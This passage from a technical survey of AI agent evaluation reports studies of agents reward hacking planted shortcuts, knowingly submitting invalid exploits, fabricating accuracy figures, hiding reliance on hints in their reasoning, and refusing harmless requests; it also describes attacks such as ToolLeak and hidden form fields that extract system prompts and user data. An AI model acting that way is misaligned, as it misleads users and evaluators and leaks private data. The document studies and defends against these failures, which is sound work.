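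In a task much like the laptop example, a pushy customer demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, models A and C handled the order correctly every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. Model B met every safety criterion and was only slightly less accurate. All three received the same kind of unfiltered record, so the amount of leakage depends heavily on the model.

Agents generally recognised obvious secrets such as passwords, but did worse when the right decision depended on context. In a technical support task, for example, some agents included a customer's access token in an email to a colleague, perhaps because the email stayed within the company.

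The two environments gave different results for the same tasks. On the six tasks Singapore designed, model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that agents often complete a task correctly but mishandle the data.

### Credentials carried between servers

Private data can also leak without reaching another person. If an agent copies an API key from a protected page into an ordinary project file, everyone who can open the file has access to the key. Reading the page and writing the file may each be permitted, so a system that checks one tool call at a time will not detect the leak.

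In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass on private data through tool arguments when nobody is trying to trick them. They gave agents eight MCP servers, including ones for files, a database, a browser and a command line, and planted fake credentials with distinctive values. Software then searched the agents' later tool calls for exact copies of those values. Five models worked through 147 tasks in several versions of the environment, for a total of 3,615 runs.

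Some tasks require the agent to copy credentials, such as a request to copy everything in a folder when its configuration file contains them. Li and colleagues therefore separated these tasks from ones that ask for something the agent could produce without the credentials, such as a report or a script. In the second group, agents still copied credentials in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2, the lowest rate among the five models, and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest.

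The rate depended even more on where the data came from and where it went. These are GPT-5.4's results for tasks in which it could have left the credentials out:

| Route | Runs | Copied a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to a local file or database | 21 | 66.7% |
| Configuration file to a script | 39 | 20.5% |
| Database to a file | 33 | 15.2% |
| File to a written document | 39 | 2.6% |
| File to another file | 18 | 0.0% |

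The interface likely explains the high rate. An agent that queries a database can request the `name` and `role` columns without ever seeing the `api_key` column, but a browser returns the page as one block of text, so the agent has to find and remove the credentials itself. Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason, along with the possibility that models learned from web-scraping code to save whole pages. They did not test these explanations separately.

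Their definition of a violation is strict in places. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write a status report from a project dashboard, and its violation in all three runs was including the administrator's email address. In another, the user wanted a database brought into line with a team directory, and the agent copied the users' API keys from the directory. This also counts as a violation, though a user might well expect the keys to match. The search for exact copies, by contrast, undercounts violations because it misses secrets that an agent paraphrased or encoded.

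### Instructions and filters

Better instructions reduce oversharing considerably. Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

- Read only the fields that the task requires, and leave out neighbouring entries.
- Apply four tests to the content, such as whether it is necessary and whether it suits the recipient.
- Before writing, state who the recipient is and what is appropriate to share with them.

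The models' average engaged leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. With refusals included, leakage fell from 37.7% to between 12.5% and 15.4%. The share of runs that included all the required items rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, reaching 86.3% with the third prompt.

The privacy instruction made the agents more useful. GPT-5.4 had refused more than 40% of the scenarios, and a clear rule about what it could share may have made it more willing to attempt them. Thinking about the recipient could also help an agent notice what that person needs to know. Three models are too few to show that the prompts would work as well for other models.

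Vague reminders do much less. In *MCPHunt*, a brief privacy reminder lowered the rate of copied credentials by at most a fifth, while detailed rules with examples had a much larger effect. The table includes the tasks that required copying:

| Model | No instruction | Brief reminder | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 12.0% |
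| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 26.9% |

Detailed privacy instructions can make agents complete fewer tasks. In *AGENTDAM*, a privacy prompt with worked examples cut GPT-4o's leakage from 36.2% to 8.5%, but the share of tasks the model completed also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. The agents sometimes refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post.

A separate filter can check the text before the agent sends it, but the filter needs information about the text's purpose. Goel and Gurevych had another model remove private material from the agents' drafts without giving it the task, so it couldn't distinguish necessary names from unnecessary ones. Leakage fell to 10.2%, but the share of outputs containing everything the user needed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%.

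Li and colleagues tried a narrower check in a small trial on web-page tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their software tracked credentials that the agent had read and intervened when the agent tried to write them elsewhere. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it reduced the share of runs with a leak only from 79.5% to 51.3%. There was no detectable loss of task success.

### Tools and forms that ask for private data

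In all these cases, the private data went into an ordinary message, file or form. An attacker can instead create a tool or form specifically to collect it.

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a malicious tool can obtain confidential context if the name or description of an argument presents that context as an input the tool needs. Their attack, ToolLeak, targeted the hidden instructions that a company gives its coding agent. Models often refuse to repeat these instructions when a user asks in the chat, but they may copy them into a tool argument, where the request looks like routine form-filling.

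Xie and colleagues first tested simulated versions of six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot. ToolLeak's average similarity to the reference instructions ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six agents, where 1 is a perfect match. No method that asked through the chat averaged more than 0.70 for any agent. With the real products, ToolLeak recovered the most text for 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. The companies keep the true instructions secret, so the researchers scored each method against the combined text that all the methods extracted.

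ToolLeak did not always recover more text than a chat request. With Copilot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it recovered only 13% of the known text, while a chat request recovered 87%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to stricter filtering of tool calls than of chat replies. A safeguard on one of the agent's outputs evidently does not protect the others.

Later attacks reach the user's own data. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tool names and descriptions that lead agents to hand over user prompts, conversation history and the list of installed tools. A malicious tool can also collect what other tools have returned. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues built tools that claim to prepare the input of a legitimate tool or process its output, so the agent calls them just before or after it. They tested 66 real tools from two popular agent frameworks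 and could insert a malicious tool next to at least 75% of them. In 72% of those cases, the malicious tool could also harvest data.

*EIA* (2024) describes the Environmental Injection Attack, in which an attacker adds a form element to a web page to collect personal information from an agent. The attacker can make the element completely transparent, so it is in the page's code but invisible on the screen. Another version imitates a genuine element of the page and puts its instructions in attributes of the code. The form can submit itself and let the agent continue its task, so the user may never notice.

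All of these attacks show what researchers could make agents do. The attacker adds the field on purpose, so these are not examples of inherited fields. They also differ from accidental oversharing because the attacker is trying to obtain the data and can change the wording when an attempt fails.

But the agent makes much the same mistake in both cases, which is to fill a space with information that happens to be available without judging properly whether the recipient should have it. Xie and colleagues list the conditions that ToolLeak requires:

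- The secret is in the agent's context when it writes the argument.
- The attacker controls a tool that the agent can call.
- The tool has a required argument that accepts free text.
- The attacker can see what the agent writes there.
- Nothing removes the secret before the agent sends it.

The courier example is almost the same, apart from the attacker. The risk level is in the agent's context, `notes` accepts free text, and the courier can read that text without anything checking it first. The only other difference is that `notes` may be optional, which puts less pressure on the agent to fill it.

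Some defences therefore work against both problems. If the shop's developers replaced the `notes` field with a short list of delivery codes, neither a careless agent nor a deceived one could use it to send the supplier's prices. Showing the agent only the parts of the order record that the task needs would keep the prices out of its context. Asking the agent to consider who will receive the data is probably less dependable against an attacker, because the attacker's tool description can give a false reason for needing it.

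## Whether agents recognise and disclose the use of a leaked field

An agent that scores higher because of a leaked field may not have noticed the leak, may have noticed it and thought the field was fair to use, or may have thought the use improper and gone ahead anyway. In each case, it may or may not tell the user that it used the field. Researchers judge this mainly from what the agent writes, including its chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model produces before it answers or acts). Noticing is harder to measure than disclosure because an agent can notice a leak without writing about it.

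An agent can read a text without noticing everything in it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes runs in which a model reviewed a file containing a faulty proof. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It may have recognised a familiar argument and not checked the version in the file.

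### BaitBench's planted shortcuts

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether agents take shortcuts in machine-learning experiments. Each task has a table of training examples, a public test set and a script that scores predictions. The agent edits its program, runs the script, logs the result and tries again until time runs out. The researchers then score the final program on a held-out set, which the agent never sees and which lacks the shortcut. Every row of data has 50 numerical features, and there are three families of shortcut:

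- **Entity overlap:** an ID shows which source, such as a user or device, a row came from. Each source has four rows in the training set and one in the public test set. The value to predict depends partly on the features and partly on an offset specific to the source, so an agent can look up the source's average. The held-out set has only new sources.
- **Near-duplicates:** each public test row is almost identical to four training rows and has exactly the same target value. An agent can find a close match and copy its value.
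- **No signal:** the features are random and the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can expect more than 50% accuracy. An agent can score higher only by fitting the public test labels.

The features explain 40% of the variation in the target, the source's offset explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. A model that uses only the features can therefore explain at most 40%. A model that takes the entity shortcut, by averaging a source's four training values, has an error variance of about $0.2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25$ and so explains about 75%.

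Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from the final program, the record of the agent's work and the scores on both test sets. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, though less reliably on the no-signal tasks. A third judge, from a model family not among the tested agents, gave a similar overall rate. People also checked 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each of the two main judges matched the human verdict in 19 of the 25 usable cases.

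On average, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking:

| Agent | All runs | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for valid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
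| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low hacking rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the other runs, it hacked 46.8% of the time. Across all agents, the hacking rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the no-signal tasks.

The prompt asking for valid work instructed agents to drop any result that seemed to depend on leakage, duplication or entity overlap, and to report the problem. This lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change. In a smaller follow-up, agents also had to label every experiment valid, invalid or unsure, and could not keep an invalid one. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

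The researchers planted the shortcuts, so they knew what to look for and could remove them from the held-out set. Similar leaks are common in real research, but Prasad and colleagues chose how much agents gained from each shortcut and, in the first two families, gave every public test row a match in the training data. The 57.1% therefore measures how readily agents exploit a shortcut that benefits them, not how often they exploit leaks in ordinary datasets.

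### What agents wrote about the shortcuts

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges considered reward hacking:

| What the agent wrote | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Discussed only overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
| Showed no awareness | 6.8% |
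| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. The clear cases are the 16.6% (113 runs). The study's figure of 92.4% for "any awareness" is the sum of the first three rows, but it includes general remarks about overfitting, which could appear in any competent machine-learning report. Agents also differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioning the method in 34.7% of its hacked runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.1%.

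The prompt asking for valid work changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In 238 matched pairs of runs where the agent hacked under both prompts, it raised the share that questioned the method from 9.7% to 26.5%, but these agents still submitted the result.

Other agents may not have realised that they were using a shortcut. In 272 of the 681 runs, neither judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the submitted code. Some standard methods predict a row's value from the most similar training rows, so they exploit near-duplicates automatically. An agent could choose one simply because it scored well. This still counts as reward hacking under the judges' instructions, which include "ordinary optimization" that leads to a misleading score.

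### The reasons agents give for exploits

In Thaman's command-line tasks, models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually making the exploit sound like sensible work. One agent found a `_meta` directory and reasoned that checking it would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Another agent submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures and cited time constraints.

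The exact wording of these examples is poor evidence. The main text calls the longer excerpts verbatim, but the appendix calls them synthetic reconstructions of patterns that recurred across runs.

A rationale suggests that the agent noticed the opportunity and chose to take it. It doesn't show that the agent considered this improper, and an appeal to efficiency suggests that it didn't. An agent can also have a rationale without telling the user what it did. The agent that made up the accuracy figures explained itself in its reasoning but presented the figures as real results in its report.

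### Answers changed by a hidden hint

An agent can also be influenced by a value that it comes across without looking for it, and a log of its actions would not show this. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* addressed the problem by hiding answers in multiple-choice questions, including in metadata. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions:

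1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The metadata hint is a tag labelled as the answer key.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count it as influenced.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledges the hint. According to Young, Anthropic's study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own average was 69.7% across 10,276 influenced answers. The table shows results for half of the models, with acknowledgements detected in two ways: by a single judge model, and by a keyword search followed by a panel of judges for unclear cases.

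| Model | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

The disclosure rate for the metadata hint was 69.9% with the single judge and 60.4% with the other method. Disclosure was least common when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before (35.5%) and most common when it was a stolen answer key (79.4%).

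DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed. A disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on the experiment as well as the model.

Some answers may also have changed by chance, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. Such changes would make the disclosure rate too low, since the model would have had nothing to disclose. This probably matters little for the metadata hint, which produced 1,531 switches to the target answer, compared with 186 when that answer was moved to the top of the list.

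The metadata result is more reassuring than Anthropic's finding, reported by Young, that models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Most users see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. In cases where the hint influenced the model, these words appeared only in the reasoning 55.4% of the time, in both places 32.4%, in neither 11.8% and only in the answer 0.5%. For metadata hints, the share found only in the reasoning was also 55.4%.

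This does not always mean that the model was hiding something. Many answers were a single letter, which is a reasonable reply to an instruction to choose one option. But in one case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option and its answer gave an invented medical explanation for the hinted one. The word search could also miss disclosures. For metadata hints it looked for "metadata", "source" and "tagged", so it would miss an answer that said only that the answer key listed C.

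*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tried to measure noticing separately by asking models afterwards whether they had seen a hint. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their original answers, but when asked, they said they had noticed it in 99.4% of cases. The 99.4% figure is weak evidence of noticing because the question was leading. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, they still reported one in 68.2% of trials. The study also lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint and later denied seeing it, far too many to be consistent with a 99.4% confirmation rate.

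### Why the disclosure rates differ

The 72% in Thaman's tests and the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can both be right because they measure different things. Thaman started with exploits that appeared in the logs. To open `_meta/trace_index.json`, an agent must choose the file and write a command, and models often explain such steps. In the hint experiments, the model receives the hint without asking for it, and the hint may change the answer without the model mentioning it in its reasoning.

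The two studies also have different standards for disclosure. In one, a rationale counts as disclosure if it explains the action, even if the agent treats the leaked file as an ordinary resource. In the other, which uses hints, the model has to acknowledge that it relied on the hint.

An agent that reads `experiment_name` in a routine reply and acts on it may leave the same log as one that ignores it. The hint experiments would detect this use, but they leave out cases in which the hint supports an answer the model would have chosen anyway. They are still the closer comparison for fields in routine replies, so if an agent doesn't mention such a field, that is weak evidence that it didn't use the field.

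### Cheating or competent work

It is often unclear whether using exposed information is wrong. An engineer searching a huge log for request IDs has good reason to use an accurate index, since the user would get the same IDs sooner. BaitBench's entity shortcut is also a sensible method if the same customers or devices will appear again. The ordinary prompt asks for the lowest error and forbids using the test labels, but it doesn't mention new entities or a held-out set, so an agent could reasonably assume the ID was there to be used.

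The opposing argument is that the score is meant to measure a skill, which a copied answer does not demonstrate. Many researchers therefore define reward hacking by what the agent does. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts taking an answer from a question's metadata as hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted solution files beside text games such as Wordle and counted every instance of an agent reading one as hacking. These rules are easy to apply consistently, but they don't account for what the agent knew about the purpose of the task.

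*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a finer rule that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses for information from the internet. A judge decides whether the internet supplied the answer itself or "the knowledge to work it out". The rule allows an agent to read a library's documentation but not to copy a published fix. It is harder to apply to a name like `antenna_trap`, which identifies the component to distrust but leaves the agent to design the drone.

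In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the planted solution in 1.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 never did, although both exploited BaitBench's shortcuts in at least half of their runs. Models may be more likely to treat reading a solution file as cheating than using an ID column. This is only a suggestion, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

Disclosure would settle many disputed cases in practice. If the agent says it took the IDs from an index, the user can decide whether that is acceptable. Made-up accuracy figures cannot be defended this way, because they are false whatever the purpose of the task.

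### What clear instructions change

If agents exploited leaks only because their instructions were ambiguous, a clear rule would stop them. In some settings it comes close. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine coding problems with defective tests. The problems had no leaked fields, but the agents could cheat by editing the tests or hard-coding answers. Each row of the table covers 360 runs:

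| Added to the task | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to reward hack | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy naming the prohibited actions | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and the share of problems solved did not fall. The tool probably helps because an agent with a broken test can report it instead of having to cheat or fail.

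BaitBench's prompt had much less effect, even though it named the shortcuts. One likely reason is that an agent knows when it is editing a test file, but has to work out that an ID column will make its score misleading. Some early trials by Prasad and colleagues fit this explanation. Agents had to train a small language model under four rules against specific cheats, such as training on the test data. They cheated in none of four runs with these rules and in four of five runs without them. These samples are tiny, and the time limits varied.

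Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate of hacking for all five models they compared but did not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning without preventing it, and the models often disguised the hacking in their reasoning.

Asking for disclosure can have side effects. When Mehta told models to look for hints and say whether they would follow them, the share that acknowledged a hint rose from 51.4% to 86.4%. But the models also followed misleading hints in 53.2% of trials, up from 29.5%, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Differences between the question sets may explain part of this. The instruction may also have drawn the models' attention to hints they would otherwise have ignored.

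## Finding and removing unintended fields

Agents often use a field without mentioning it, and asking them about it can change what they do. Developers therefore have to examine the interface itself and experiment with it. An audit can go in this order:

1. List every field and route the agent can reach, and compare the list with what the task needs.
2. Run agents without the information they are supposed to need, and see whether they still succeed.
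3. Remove suspect fields one at a time, in a random half of runs.
4. Put a false value in a suspect field, and see whether the agent's behaviour follows it.
5. Read the trajectories, the full records of what agents saw, wrote and did.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The developer should make the list from a recorded run, because a wrapper or harness can add fields that the documentation leaves out. The recording should include the exact text a language model received, or the numbers that went into a trained policy's network, with a label for each slot. A recording will miss routes that the agent could have used but didn't, so the developer should also log in with the agent's account and check which files and network addresses are open.

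For the flight-booking agent, whose test is whether it checks the fare conditions, part of the list might look like this:

| Field or route | Does the task need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `flights` | Yes | Keep |
| `metadata.task_id` | No, and it names what the test measures | Remove |
| `reward` | Only if the agent should see its score | Usually remove |
| `include_internal` | No | Remove |
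| `/openapi.json` | No | Block |

Some information isn't in any named field. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a method must work out which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always put causes before their effects. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without this restriction. The researchers built this test themselves, so it shows that the order could be exploited, not that agents had exploited it. An audit should therefore cover the order, number and format of values as well as field names.

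### Running agents without the intended information

If an agent succeeds without the information it is supposed to need, it is getting the answer from something else. The SMACv2 paper applies this test by training StarCraft policies on little more than a step counter. To test a language model, a developer could empty the log file the model is supposed to search, or disable the tool it is supposed to use, and leave everything else in place.

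The simplest check is to run an agent that submits nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend doing this on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. Shao and colleagues found this flaw in WildClawBench, where the grader gave full credit to an empty submission.

Scores on tasks with a fixed set of answers should be compared with the score from guessing. In Shi, Tsien and colleagues' *VEX-BENCH* (2026), agents decide whether a known vulnerability in a software component affects a project that uses it. The correct answer is "not affected" in 53 of the 75 cases, so an agent that always gives this answer is right 70.7% of the time without reading any code.

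The model can also succeed from memory if it saw the answer in training. Failure does not prove that the interface has no unintended channels, because some fields, such as the `sensor_id` that shows whether a test result is reliable, are useful only in combination with the intended information.

### Removing one field at a time

In a field ablation, the harness should include or omit the field at random in each run and keep the model, prompt and step limit the same. Otherwise, the runs with the field may differ from those without it in other ways, as they may have in the drone benchmark, where Chen and colleagues identified the leaked trials after they had run.

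Shao and colleagues call the resulting difference the Mislead gap:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. They report gaps of 0.447 to 1.00 in five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Not all of these gaps come from randomised experiments. The 0.447 gap comes from Frontier Science, a set of research problems where agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447, so the figure seems to compare runs grouped by what the agents did rather than by random assignment. If papers were easier to find for the easier problems, the gap would overstate the effect of copying.

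Removing fields one at a time can also miss a leak that appears in two places. If a scenario's name is in both the prompt's heading and a tool's reply, deleting only one of them won't change the score. It is safer to remove all the suspect fields first and then restore them one at a time. If the score drops when they are all gone but no single field brings it back, the developer should try restoring pairs.

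A drop in the score after removing a field doesn't prove that the field is improper, because removing any useful information lowers the score. The developer still has to decide whether the agent was meant to have the field.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose agents pass 60% of runs without a field, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 78.5%. This is the same size as the 18.5-point difference in the drone benchmark. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

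$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two pass rates are $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.785$. The first $z$ value is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the field has no effect. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.240 + 0.169)}{0.0342} \approx 94$$

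or 188 runs in total. Smaller effects need many more:

| Pass rate with the field | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 78.5% | 94 |
| 70% | 354 |
| 65% | 1,468 |

Testing many fields also takes more runs per group, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests ten fields and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among them, detecting the 18.5-point rise requires about 160.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. The developer runs each task once with the field and once without it, then looks only at the tasks where the two results differ. McNemar's test, which *EnvOS* (2026) uses for paired runs of computer-use agents, analyzes these pairs. If the results differ in a quarter of the pairs, about 55 pairs (110 runs) are enough to detect the 18.5-point rise.

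The formula assumes independent runs, so 94 repetitions of one task would provide little evidence about other tasks. Comparing one run of a benchmark before a fix with one run after it is also unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 SWE-bench Verified trajectories in which the pass rate varied by up to 6 points depending on which run the researchers selected. A 5-point drop after a fix could therefore be due to chance.

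### Putting a false value in a field

An agent that gets the right answer may have solved the task or used the field. A developer can tell which by giving the field a false value. In the flight example, the developer could change `task_id` from `cheapest_fare_is_nonrefundable` to `cheapest_fare_is_refundable`. An agent that trusts the name will book the cheapest fare without opening the conditions. If agents skip the conditions in 10% of runs without the field and 55% of runs with the false value, the field accounts for the increase of 45 percentage points.

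The test can miss agents that read the field, compare its value with other evidence and reject it. These agents might still rely on a true value, so an absence of errors does not show that they ignore the field. Agents are more likely to reject a very implausible value, which may also make them suspect a test.

Developers can also put deliberately wrong answers in the answer key for some test items, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes. An agent that gives one of these answers may have seen the key, but it may also have guessed, found the question ambiguous or benefited from a bug in the grader. The paper therefore recommends treating a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

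*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes hiding canaries, which are long random strings, where an honest agent has no reason to look. An agent can't guess such a string by luck, so if it repeats one, it has reached a part of the system that should have been closed. Canaries will miss some leaks, because an agent can read a file and use its contents without repeating the string.

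### Reading the trajectories

Trajectories show how an agent found a field and what it did next, but people cannot read enough of them to catch rare exploits. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read about 1,000 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

CAISI therefore uses language models as reviewers. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known cheats with examples. It rates its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. The system averages the scores of several reviewers and reports cases that score at least 5. Including the intended solution made the reviewers more reliable, particularly on hacking puzzles, where an unusual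 route to the answer may be legitimate.

Shao and colleagues' system, HackDetect, uses a narrower criterion. It counts a run only if a language model finds evidence that the benchmark exposed something, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A run doesn't count if the agent opened a hidden answer file but did not use it. HackDetect agreed with human reviewers on all 21 runs in a small test that included such cases.

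In another test with 53 Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of the 38 in which an agent had copied from the source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest solutions. Shao and colleagues report that 94% of the flagged runs were real cases (a precision of 0.94), but this depends on how common copying is. If only 5% of runs involved copying and the error rates stayed the same, about 20% of the flagged runs would be real cases. This estimate is rough because it rests on 12 honest runs, but it shows why people should check the flagged cases before reporting a rate.

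HackDetect flagged 431 of 2,385 runs (18%) across 15 benchmarks. The rate ranged from 67% of successful Frontier Science runs to none on five sets of tasks. The researchers had already selected some groups of runs as suspicious, so the overall rate does not estimate how common exploitation is. The agents exploited these channels unprompted, but many cases involved published answers rather than inherited fields.

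### Scanners and checklists

Scanners look for flaws before any agent runs. BenchJack, the system that found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, combines a coding agent with ordinary code-analysis tools. The number of flaws is a poor measure of the damage, because most of them affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless.

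Wang and colleagues also tested whether a coding agent could repair the flaws. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost always stopped working. But BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, so rerunning the original exploit is a poor test of a fix. In that second search, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The repairs worked better on benchmarks that already separated the agent from the grader well.

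Another way to search is to tell an agent to cheat. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* suggests giving the agent a budget, such as $10,000, and treating the environment as secure for practical purposes if the agent fails. The result applies only to that agent and budget, so a stronger model requires a new test.

Two published checklists cover many of the same risks:

- **Agentic Benchmark Checklist:** *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides its checks into whether the task requires the intended skill, whether the grader recognises success, and whether the report gives enough detail. The flaws it covers have inflated measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, which means doubling it.
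- **Agent-Eval Checklist:** Wang and colleagues turned the flaws they knew about into 30 yes-or-no checks. These include keeping answers out of the agent's files, running the grader outside its container, and limiting internet access to the addresses a task needs.

Neither yield figure is specific to inherited fields. None of the 30 checks directly covers descriptive names in an agent's observations, so a benchmark could pass nearly all of them and still send `experiment_name` with every reply. The last check, an attempt to break the whole evaluation, might find that field.

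### Filtering fields and replacing names

The most direct remedy is a list of permitted fields for each task. The harness copies only these into the agent's observation:

```python
ALLOWED = {"id", "price", "fare_conditions"}

observation = [
    {name: flight[name] for name in ALLOWED if name in flight}
    for flight in reply["flights"]
]
```

The `metadata` dictionary never reaches the agent, and neither does any field that a later version of the framework adds. A list of forbidden fields would let those added fields through.

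Filtering differs from telling the agent to ignore a field. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, make this distinction for text planted by attackers, and it applies equally to leftover fields. Let $q$ be the probability that the field is still visible after the defence. The overall risk that the agent outputs the protected value is

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

where $p_{\text{open}}$ is the risk when the field is visible and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the risk when it is hidden. A warning leaves $q$ at 1, so everything depends on the agent's restraint. Suppose a filter misses the field in 5% of runs, and the agent repeats the value in 60% of runs where it is visible and 1% where it is not. The risk is then about 4%.

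Filters fail when a permitted field also contains the information. For example, a list of field names will not catch a `description` that mentions the answer. The list can also become an inherited problem if a developer copies it to a task in which `fare_conditions` is the answer.

If the agent needs an identifier, the harness can replace a descriptive one with a random code and record what the code means in a private log. Chen and colleagues' patch for the drone benchmark similarly masks the scenario's name. The harness should generate a new code for every run, because an agent in training can learn what a fixed code means.

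The code must also be unpredictable. Shao and colleagues built a test in which the random generator's seed (the number that starts it) was visible as a setting. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first observation, and could then choose the best action every time. Its program never opened a private file, so a search for forbidden file access would have found nothing.

### Moving the grader elsewhere

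Answers and scoring code are safest on a separate machine, or at least in a separate container with no network route from the agent. The grader should copy the agent's work into that environment and check it there. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows this pattern. The agent that improves a model cannot reach the final test set, and a separate agent computes the score with standard code.

A grader on a separate machine is still exposed if it accepts input without checking it, for example by running text from the agent as code or using a results file that the agent could have written.

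Feedback can also leak the answers. In EdgeBench, whose cases Shao and colleagues include in their analysis, agents reconstructed hidden targets from repeated scores. The score with this shortcut was 0.835 higher than without it. Limiting the number of submissions or rounding the scores would slow this down, but would also give agents that don't use the shortcut less to learn from.

### VEX-Bench's safeguards

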